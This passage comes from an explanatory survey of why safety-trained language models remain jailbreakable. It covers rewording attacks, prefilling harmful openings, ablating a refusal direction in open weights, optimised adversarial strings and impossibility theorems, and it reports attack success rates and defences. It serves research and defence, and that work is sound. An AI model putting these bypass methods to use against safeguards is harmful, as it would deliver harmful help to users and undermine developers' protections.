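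GPT-3.5 answered 29 of the original questions, and plain paraphrases got it to answer more often than the other new questions did. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had trained on the benchmark's questions. If so, a perfect score on them showed mainly that the models had learned to refuse those particular questions.

Later work supports the suspicion that benchmarks make models look safer than they are. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that over 45% of the 520 harmful requests in *AdvBench*, a widely used benchmark, are near-duplicates. The requests also use blunt, incriminating language that a real attacker would avoid. When Golchin and Wetter removed that language but kept the intent, the average attack success rate across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. They also moved some requests out of a real-world setting, so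 the rise doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 leading models on harmful requests rewritten in literary and scholarly styles. Direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, while the rewritten ones succeeded between 37% and 65% of the time, depending on the style. The rewritten prompts also gave the model a demanding interpretive task, so they probably exploited competing objectives as well as unfamiliar wording.

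Rewritten prompts succeeded 16.7% of the time on Anthropic's models, about 42% on OpenAI's, and more than 65% on models from several other companies. The researchers used the companies' public interfaces, so separate filters may account for part of the difference. Even so, a spread this wide suggests that much of the weakness depends on what a developer does. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of requests in verse, found that more capable models in a family weren't necessarily more robust.

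Relying on wording also makes models refuse some harmless requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examined such requests. Replacing one suspicious-sounding word with an innocent synonym cut the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

It is less clear why safe behaviour generalises worse than other things a model learns. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, flying a drone or doing office tasks with customer records. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well than the unsafe behaviour. This is evidence that safety can be harder to learn in a general form, at least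 in those settings, and that a shortage of training examples is not the only problem.

These experiments don't show that the mismatch is permanent. A developer who adds each missed style to the training set will always be behind, because new abilities keep making new styles possible. But a model that learned to recognise the purpose of a request in any form it could understand would not have this mismatch. Wei and colleagues called for roughly this when they argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model's other abilities, but they didn't know how to train such mechanisms.

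### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Safety training can also miss prompts because of where in the response it has its effect. The probability of a harmful response $h$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

Making the first token $h_1$ very unlikely makes the whole product small, even if the second factor doesn't change. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly does this, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared, token by token on harmful answers, Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

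A second experiment showed how much the first words of a response affect the rest. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. The rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started the same model's responses with the first few words of a refusal. The safety-trained version almost never complied on its own, but it complied 42% of the time when its response started with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time with 40 tokens.

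Qi and colleagues blame the training data for these misses. People who write example responses don't write ones that begin to help with a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so it never gets a low score for one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a cause from the mathematics of training. Language models tend to continue a response the way it began, so once a response begins "I cannot", a model can continue the refusal fairly well even before safety training. If the next token in a training example already has probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. As $p$ approaches 1, the derivative approaches 0, so training on that token changes the model very little. *Rethinking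 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes shallow refusals to token-by-token training, whichever safety method a developer uses.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability rose steeply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5. The training signal therefore weakens but doesn't vanish, so the argument explains only a tendency.

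Shallowness is the defect that developers can most clearly reduce. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, using examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. When 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, this training cut compliance from 57% to 4.5%. It helped less against optimised strings added to the prompt, whose success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. More recent methods reach further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in a staged order, which suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it decides whether to answer, and most of the effect of training moves to that assessment.

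Depth alone isn't enough, however. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed in the middle of a long refusal could turn the rest of the response harmful. A user who controls only the prompt can't normally insert such a passage, but the result shows that a model may continue harmful content wherever it begins. Developers can't simply train that tendency away, since it also keeps ordinary responses coherent, so they have to teach the model when to break off. The information it would need seems to be available. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harmfulness get clearer as a harmful response goes on, although they show up mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

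### A single direction for refusal

Those internal signs are patterns in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing text. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for a set of harmful instructions and for a set of harmless ones, and took the difference:

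$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

They calculated this at many points in each model and kept the version that best controlled refusals. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Erasing the component along $r$ made the models answer harmful requests. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, this erasure raised Qwen 7B's compliance from 7% to 79%, while most of its scores on general tests hardly changed.

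This is a lasting problem for anyone who publishes a model's weights, because other people can edit them. Users who can only write prompts can't edit the weights, so the finding bears on adversarial prompts only if a prompt can have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues found a string that did this in a small Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. When they added the optimised string to 128 harmful instructions, activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level for harmless instructions. A random string of the same length left it high. The optimised string had shifted attention in key parts of the network from the request to itself. This result comes from one string on one model, and the researchers don't present it as a general account of jailbreaks.

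Researchers also don't know what the direction represents. It might stand for refusal, or for something like danger that usually leads to refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two papers from 2025 that suggest a single direction is too simple an account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reported that a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. If that holds widely, many failures occur after the model has detected the harm. Those failures would be easier to fix through training, which would need to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing instead of teaching the concept of harm again.

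Newer tests support part of the original finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. But pushing activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, which suggests that the kinds of refusal share a core and each also has parts of its own. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the 2024 method to extract a direction from the newer Qwen3-8B and from Llama-3.1-8B, to study why models refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour is localised, but warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

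### The Purple Problem

A model can answer a harmful request because it was trained with a bad definition of harm, or because it didn't learn to apply a good definition to every prompt. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated these causes by using a definition that nobody could dispute. They counted a response as bad if it contained the word "purple" and acceptable otherwise.

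They used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 for testing. They then fine-tuned three open models with about 7 billion parameters each on pairs of responses, one with the word and one without. All three models avoided the word on every test question.

Kim and colleagues next gave an attacker full access to the weights and searched for strings of tokens that, when added to a question, would make the fine-tuned models say "purple" again. With these strings, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers then added such strings to half of the training prompts and trained again. The retrained models resisted all new strings made against the earlier version, but failed when the attacker repeated the search against them.

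| Share of responses without "purple" | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, before training | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Ordinary questions, after fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained model, strings made against the earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained model, strings made against it | 8.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% |

The last attack failed on Llama-2-chat until the researchers left out the markers that normally frame a conversation. Training also made attacks harder by requiring longer strings and more search. A string of 20 tokens and 100 search steps were enough against the original Llama-IT. The fine-tuned version took at least 100 tokens and 500 steps, and the retrained one 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Even so, the search was still well within the attacker's reach.

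Changing or screening the prompt did no better. Kim and colleagues tried rewording each question, adding examples of refusals, and rejecting improbable text. Each defence worked on ordinary questions, but against attacks designed for it, the models avoided the word "purple" only 0% to 37.5% of the time. The only reliable defence was a program that blocked any response containing the word.

These training methods therefore failed to enforce a very simple rule, even with a perfect definition and thousands of correctly labelled examples. A language model could still obey the rule, because a programmer could edit its weights so that any token able to complete the word had almost no chance of appearing, though this would make the model's other writing somewhat worse. Since such weights exist and fine-tuning on examples didn't find them, the failure on this problem comes from the training method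 rather than from language models in general.

Nobody can write a similar edit for harmful outputs, and a word search doesn't work as well for them either. When Kim and colleagues used a classifier from a well-known safety benchmark as an output filter on a reading comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of a model's harmless answers. Defining harm remains a separate problem, which a one-word rule avoids by design.

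The purple rule also differs from a real safety policy in what a model has to learn. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (2024) notes that models trained to avoid "purple" often gave wrong answers, because it is hard to keep the meaning without the word. A safety policy is about meaning, and a model might generalise better from a rule that makes sense of its examples than from a ban on one correct answer. An attacker also needs only one word to break the purple rule, but needs hundreds of mostly correct tokens to get useful help with a weapon, so a model that can still refuse late in a response has many more chances to stop.

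## Do theorems show that every model has adversarial prompts?

No theorem can show that every possible language model has adversarial prompts, because a model that gives the same refusal to every prompt has none. If writing "purple" were the only forbidden act, a model whose weights had been edited so that it could never write the word would have none either. Existing theorems start from premises meant to describe useful models after safety training, and they apply to a real model only if it satisfies those premises.

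### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text. In their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence. They write the model's distribution over whole texts as

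$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt. It is as if the model decided at random, with probability $\alpha$, to write as a villain. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but a prompt $s$ changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds of the ill-behaved component} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

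Suppose the ill-behaved component has a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under it as under the well-behaved one. After $n$ sentences, the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component are about $2^n$ to a million. The odds are roughly even after 20 sentences, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. After 27 sentences they are about 134 to 1, so the ill-behaved component has over 99% of the weight. If further training cuts the original weight a thousandfold, the attacker needs only about ten more sentences.

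The theorem generalises this example. It requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, and the ill-behaved component's average score to stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. It also requires the evidence to keep coming. In text written by the ill-behaved component, each new sentence must raise the logarithm of the ratio $P_-/P_+$ by more than some fixed $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is. Under these premises, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and that

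$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences are enough. In the example $\beta$ is $\log 2$, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives 29 sentences.

Several common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer draws $n$ responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. In the example, that is ten more sentences when $n = 1{,}000$. Under some further assumptions, a protective instruction at the start of the prompt lengthens the attack by an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to outweigh those too.

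Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to express disagreeable attitudes and used its sentences as the prompt. The original chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. A standard protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that $\beta$ for Llama models was between 5 and 20. Even at 5, each sentence is about 150 times as likely under the ill-behaved component, so an example in which each sentence only doubles the odds understates how quickly a prompt can work. But the experiments were about attitudes, and getting a model to adopt an attitude is much easier than getting it to give correct instructions for a weapon.

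### Is a real model such a mixture?

Any distribution over text can be split into two parts, for instance by the source of the training data. The theorem also assumes that one part stays bad, and stays distinguishable from the other, for as long as the text continues, which is harder to satisfy. The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but that doesn't follow.

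A model that writes a bad sentence one time in a million, whatever came before, has a positive probability of bad behaviour, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires an ill-behaved component with a fixed positive weight, and that component would have to keep writing bad sentences. This model writes $n$ bad sentences in a row with probability $10^{-6n}$, which soon falls below any fixed weight.

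The theorem assumes that the model gives a fixed positive weight to a component, meaning a whole way of writing. This doesn't follow from the fact that no bad text has a probability of exactly zero. Training might remove the component entirely and leave only isolated lapses. Someone who repeated a request often enough would still find the lapses, but a longer prompt wouldn't make them more likely.

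In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the mixture premise. They studied prompts that contain many examples of a behaviour. If a model is a mixture, each example should shift the mixture's weights by Bayes' rule, which predicts how quickly the model will take up the behaviour. They first trained small models on text drawn equally from five artificial sources, so that a mixture was the right description of the data. The Bayesian formula, given the first 5% of each learning curve, predicted the rest with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the best of three rival formulas.

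They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its post-training, which includes safety training. Post-training had lowered the initial weight of harmful behaviour, but the model still picked that behaviour up from examples as readily as before. This is what one would expect from Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

Other results from the artificial data are less favourable to the theorem. After fine-tuning, the rival formulas, which don't assume a mixture, fitted the curves about as well as the Bayesian one, so a good fit doesn't establish that a model is a mixture. Light fine-tuning mainly changed the weights of the five sources, but with enough fine-tuning the models also lost some of their ability to pick up the unwanted sources from examples. This suggests that training can do more than shrink $\alpha$, although larger models needed more fine-tuning to lose that ability, which isn't encouraging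 for the largest ones.

A limit on prompt length would be a poor defence if the other premises held. Even if the ill-behaved component started with a weight of $10^{-100}$, 339 sentences that each doubled its odds would give it over 99% of the weight, and current models accept prompts far longer than that. But each sentence might add less evidence than the one before. If the first sentence doubles the odds and each later one raises the log-odds by half as much as the previous one, the sentences together can never multiply the odds by more than four, so a weight of one in a million stays below about four in a million. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to evidence that weakens slowly as the prompt gets longer, but the conclusion no longer follows if there is a limit to the total evidence a prompt can supply.

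Safety training can directly affect whether this premise holds. A hostile prompt is evidence that bad behaviour will follow only if the two occurred together in the model's training text. Training a model on hostile prompts followed by refusals teaches it to expect refusals after such prompts, though this may not generalize to unfamiliar ones.

Training may also shorten the prompt an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger in the chat version of Llama than in the pretrained model, which suggests that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. If training cut the weight in the example from one in a million to one in a billion but raised $\beta$ fivefold, an attacker would need six sentences for even odds instead of 20. They leave this effect of training as an open conjecture.

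They also concede that the theorem covers only the next sentence. To cover a long harmful answer, they would have to score whole passages, which would change the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that alter the model's internal computation while it runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, studies steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. Under the paper's assumptions, steering can guarantee good behaviour, but the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of the vector's size, while the improvement in behaviour grows only in proportion to it.

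### A statistical lower bound

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split each prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. A harmful concept has $n$ possible responses, some harmful and some safe, and the model gives each a probability. These probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a geometric figure called a simplex. The model counts as jailbroken if the harmful responses together have probability at least $p$. Su and colleagues set $p$ very low, since an attacker needs about $1/p$ tries to get one harmful response.

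They treat training as a process that draws a model at random from some distribution. Their theorem, headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives a lower bound on the attacker's chance:

$$\Pr(\text{jailbreak}) \;\ge\; 1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far an attacker can move the model's output by changing the query. $1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, approximates the share of the simplex that is safe and out of the attacker's reach. $\gamma_s$ is the maximum density of trained models in that region, relative to a uniform distribution over the whole simplex.

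For example, with one refusal, 100 harmful responses and $p$ at 1%, a model is safe only if it refuses more than 99% of the time. Even before the attacker changes the prompt, the safe region makes up only $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$, of the simplex, so a model picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be unsafe.

But developers don't pick models uniformly at random. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time lies inside that tiny region, and safety training deliberately aims for that region. If training put every model in the part of the region that the attacker can't reach, $\gamma_s$ would be large enough to make the bound zero or negative, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge this by claiming a high chance of a jailbreak only if training hasn't concentrated the models in an extremely safe area. The geometry shows how precise safety training has to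 be, but it doesn't show that the training must fail.

Two of the premises also assume much of what is in dispute. One is that the attacker can move the output towards harm by a distance $\varepsilon$, which would be zero for a model that responded only to the concept, not the wording. The other is that harmful responses survive safety training. Su and colleagues support this second premise with experiments in which other researchers obtained harmful responses just by changing how the software sampled tokens. Both premises were fair descriptions of models in 2024, but a theorem about all training would have to settle whether better training could make them false.

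In their slides on the paper, Su and colleagues limit the impossibility result to "current RLHF-based safety alignment" and offer a partial fix. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) penalises a model for drifting from its earlier version, and they blame this penalty because the earlier version still gives harmful responses. For harmful prompts, their fix measures drift from how the earlier version responds to a safer form of the prompt, such as the same prompt preceded by a reminder about ethical standards.

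They compared the two versions on direct requests and ten kinds of attack. The average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that worked, fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on the benchmark *HarmBench* and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from *AdvBench*. A score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The gain is modest, but it came from changing an assumption built into the usual training method.

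### Does every output have an input?

A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard building block of models like GPT is surjective for almost all settings of its weights. The exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so training would practically never produce one. The proof assumes nothing about the training data or objective, so if it applied to chatbots, no amount of safety training could eliminate adversarial prompts.

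The central argument is short. In most modern models, each layer adds a correction to its input:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the input to a limited size. The correction $f$ is continuous, so on inputs of limited size it can't exceed some bound $M$. If $x$ were a single number, $g(x)$ would go from far below zero to far above it as $x$ did, because the correction is too small to prevent that. Since $g$ has no jumps, it would take every value in between.

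Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for real layers, which work on thousands of numbers at once. For any target $y$, the map that takes $x$ to $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ sends a sufficiently large ball into itself, so it maps some point $x^*$ to itself. Rearranging gives $g(x^*) = y$. A stack of such layers is also surjective, because one can work backwards from the output one layer at a time.

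The inputs in this proof are vectors of real numbers, but a user can only type tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens corresponds to only 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so an input that the proof shows to exist may not be one a user can type. Similarly, $x + \sin x$ equals 0.5 for some real number $x$, but not for any whole number.

The theorem's outputs also differ from chat responses, because it covers a single pass through the model, which produces one vector for each position in the input. A chatbot feeds each new token back in before it generates the next. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails for two steps of a simplified version of this process, in which the model feeds back its output vector. The layers can add only a limited correction to that vector, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first. The outputs the model can't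 reach may all be harmless, so this limit doesn't make it safe. Still, Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to prompt-based attacks.

Surjectivity of the layers also doesn't guarantee that every word can appear. Most language models normalise the last layer's vector before turning it into a score for each token, which keeps the scores within fixed limits. A large enough edit to the weights can outweigh those scores, so a model could obey the purple rule even if its layers were surjective.

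Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for inputs in practice, using GPT-2, a small model. They chose 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of random words. For each text, they adjusted the input vectors until the model's output matched it. They succeeded with all 45, at about ten seconds per token. However, they tuned one input vector for each output token, so the input already contained the whole text in another form.

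Whether an output counts as harmful when the prompt had to contain it depends on the developer's aim. Most chatbots will print a given sentence if someone asks them to repeat it. If the developer wants the model never to print a slur, repeating one is a failure, and training could target it. But if the developer wants to withhold help that an attacker doesn't already have, repeating the attacker's own instructions doesn't provide any. Jiang and Haghtalab note that even a program that only copies its input is surjective, and they accept that an attacker can't use surjectivity alone to extract information that the attacker lacks.

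Surjectivity would guarantee at most that some prompt produces a given opening, such as a cheerful agreement to help. An attacker may need only that opening if the model then supplies the dangerous part itself. This was a real weakness of models whose refusals depended on only the first few tokens of the response. But what follows the opening depends on training, and Qi and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to break off a harmful response after it has begun.

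The argument is stronger for robots. An attacker may already know exactly which movement would do damage, so there is no information to keep from them. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for a common type of robot controller, almost any sequence of movements has some sequence of observations that would cause it. The observations are continuous, so the problem with tokens doesn't arise, but the proof doesn't show that a real camera could record them.

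Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone isn't a sufficient defence. This evidence is weak for language models because the result is about vectors, which differ greatly from typed prompts. Actual jailbreaks are much stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

### Exact and approximate guarantees

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, also work with vectors, but they examine what a useful model would need to be robust. They define refusal-escape directions as small changes to a harmful input that push the model towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. To remove these directions, the model's main components would have to cancel them exactly for harmful inputs while still handling harmless inputs properly.

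Chen and colleagues assume that the functions involved are analytic. An analytic function's values on any small region determine its values everywhere else, as with a polynomial. So if cancelling the escape directions requires one analytic function and answering harmless requests well requires another, no single setting of the weights can produce both exactly.

The theorem only rules out a model that does both jobs exactly. The function $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is analytic, yet it is within $10^{-43}$ of 0 for all $x$ below −1 and within $10^{-43}$ of 1 for all $x$ above 1. A model might similarly come very close to doing both jobs, which could be enough because strict elimination allows a tiny probability of bad behaviour. The assumption can also fail in models that send different inputs through different subnetworks, since they may then apply different formulas to harmful and harmless prompts.

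Chen and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by moving in a straight line through the space of input vectors, from a harmful prompt that the model refused to a jailbreak version that it answered. In many cases the model began to comply within the first 5% of the way. Refusal therefore seems to be fragile around these prompts, at least when an attacker can choose vectors freely, since the points in between can't be typed as text.

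Another recent theorem, from *RAPO* (2026), gives a lower bound on the reasoning a model needs before it can refuse a harmful prompt. The paper models a prompt as an average of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones. In this simplified setting, the number of safety-related reasoning steps needed grows at least in proportion to $k$, so an attacker can raise the minimum by adding harmless concepts. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that refuses every such prompt, provided it has enough time to reason.

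There are also theorems in the other direction. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit what any prompt can do to a chatbot with a narrow subject. They train a small guide model only on text about that subject. The main model $L$ then drafts a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, and the system accepts the draft only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}$ times $G(y)$, the probability that the guide gives the same text. After $T$ rejected drafts it declines to answer. For every possible prompt, the probability that the whole system $M$ gives the response $y$ therefore satisfies

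$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker can't influence the right-hand side. Suppose a forbidden response has 20 tokens, the guide gives each token a probability of one in a thousand, and the threshold lets the main model exceed the guide's probability tenfold per token. With one draft, no prompt can make that response more likely than $10^{-40}$.

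This guarantee covers one response at a time. The total risk is a sum over all forbidden responses, which are far too numerous to list, so Emde and colleagues certify examples from a test set instead. They tried the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. A guide would be much harder to build for a general assistant, which has to discuss chemistry and computer security with nearly everyone. The guarantee also depends on the system rejecting drafts, not on the main model's weights alone. Even so, the bound holds for every prompt, on a system that does something useful.

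### Existence and search

These theorems don't establish AI Village's claim that vulnerability to jailbreaks is a fundamental limitation of the technology, though the claim may be right. Even where their premises hold, the theorems don't show how hard an adversarial prompt is to find. For example, the ten-token sequence imagined earlier existed, but nobody could have found it by blind guessing.

Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts by sampling text from the ill-behaved component, which an attacker can't normally access. Their experiment shows that sampling from a fine-tuned copy of the model can work instead when the goal is to elicit an attitude. It is less clear that this would work for dangerous knowledge. An attacker who already had an ill-behaved model as capable as the target wouldn't need to jailbreak the target, though a weaker copy might still help.

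An attacker who sees only finished responses gets little guidance at first. In the example with a weight of one in a million, the ill-behaved component takes over about once in 31,000 tries after five well-chosen sentences, and about once in 1,000 after ten. The attacker therefore has to choose the right sentences long before the responses show whether they are working. Access to the model's exact probabilities would make the search far easier, because the attacker would see each doubling immediately. Jiang and Haghtalab's search on GPT-2 required even more access, because they used GPT-2's weights to calculate each adjustment and fed in vectors directly.

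Jiang and Haghtalab accept that an input can exist without anyone being able to find it efficiently. They doubt that this offers much protection, because an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful requests and, judging by the number of jailbreaks in practice, computing power is rarely the obstacle. That inference from experience is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it could stop holding if training improves. They suggest measuring how much of a harmful response an attacker must already know, and how many queries it takes to find a prompt that produces something close to that response. A theorem about those quantities would bear on elimination in the budget sense.

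## What did image classifiers and Go programs show about closing the gap?

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, provide the longest test so far of whether training can close the gap. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. The altered picture is called an adversarial example and is the image counterpart of an adversarial prompt. RobustBench, a project that ranks defences, counts more than 3,000 papers on the topic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, cuts the accuracy of nearly all classifiers that lack special training to below 10%.

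### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on images $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss on the worst allowed version of each image instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

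Here $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that an attacker may make. The attacker tries to achieve the maximum, and the developer tries to make that maximum as small as possible. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, and usually restrict $S$ to changes within the limit of 8 steps per pixel mentioned earlier.

Training alternates between the two. For each image in a batch, the program starts from a random allowed change and calculates how the loss depends on every pixel. It then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range:

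$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ does the pulling back. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps. They then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels, and attacked the next batch using the new weights.

If the search always found the true maximum, a loss near zero would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the model on those images. The search can stop at a lesser peak, however. To see how much this mattered, the researchers restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high, which suggests that the search rarely misses anything much worse. (Certified defences replace the search with a proof.)

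The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack has altered each one within $S$. It takes the worst case around each image and then averages over images. This makes it less strict than the worst-case error defined earlier, because an attacker who could also choose the image would need only one failure.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% of attacked ones. On handwritten digits, a model trained the same way labelled 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks might be achievable.

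The attack used in training has to be strong. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that models trained on a one-step attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8 correctly classified 84.89% of ordinary images but none of the images altered by AutoAttack.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have proposed several causes of adversarial examples, and each implies a different fix. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) examined geometry as a possible cause. The researchers replaced images with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, and trained a network to say which sphere a point was on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But when the researchers moved points along the inner sphere, which had a radius of 1, they found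 mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that isn't extremely small. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if any model gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

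where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The only cure for this problem is a lower test error, and a complete cure requires a test error of exactly zero.

On the spheres, a simpler network, better suited to the task, learned a perfect rule from 50 million points. When trained on one million points, it made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but 325 of the 500 numbers that shape its boundary were outside the range that a perfect rule needs. In another run, the researchers started from a perfect rule and continued training. After 1,000 steps, the average loss had fallen but the network had adversarial examples, because the training objective rewarded a lower average loss even when the worst case got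 worse.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Even there, the geometry makes small errors harmful but not unavoidable. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to any class of data that takes up enough of the available space, but it is unclear whether real photographs do.

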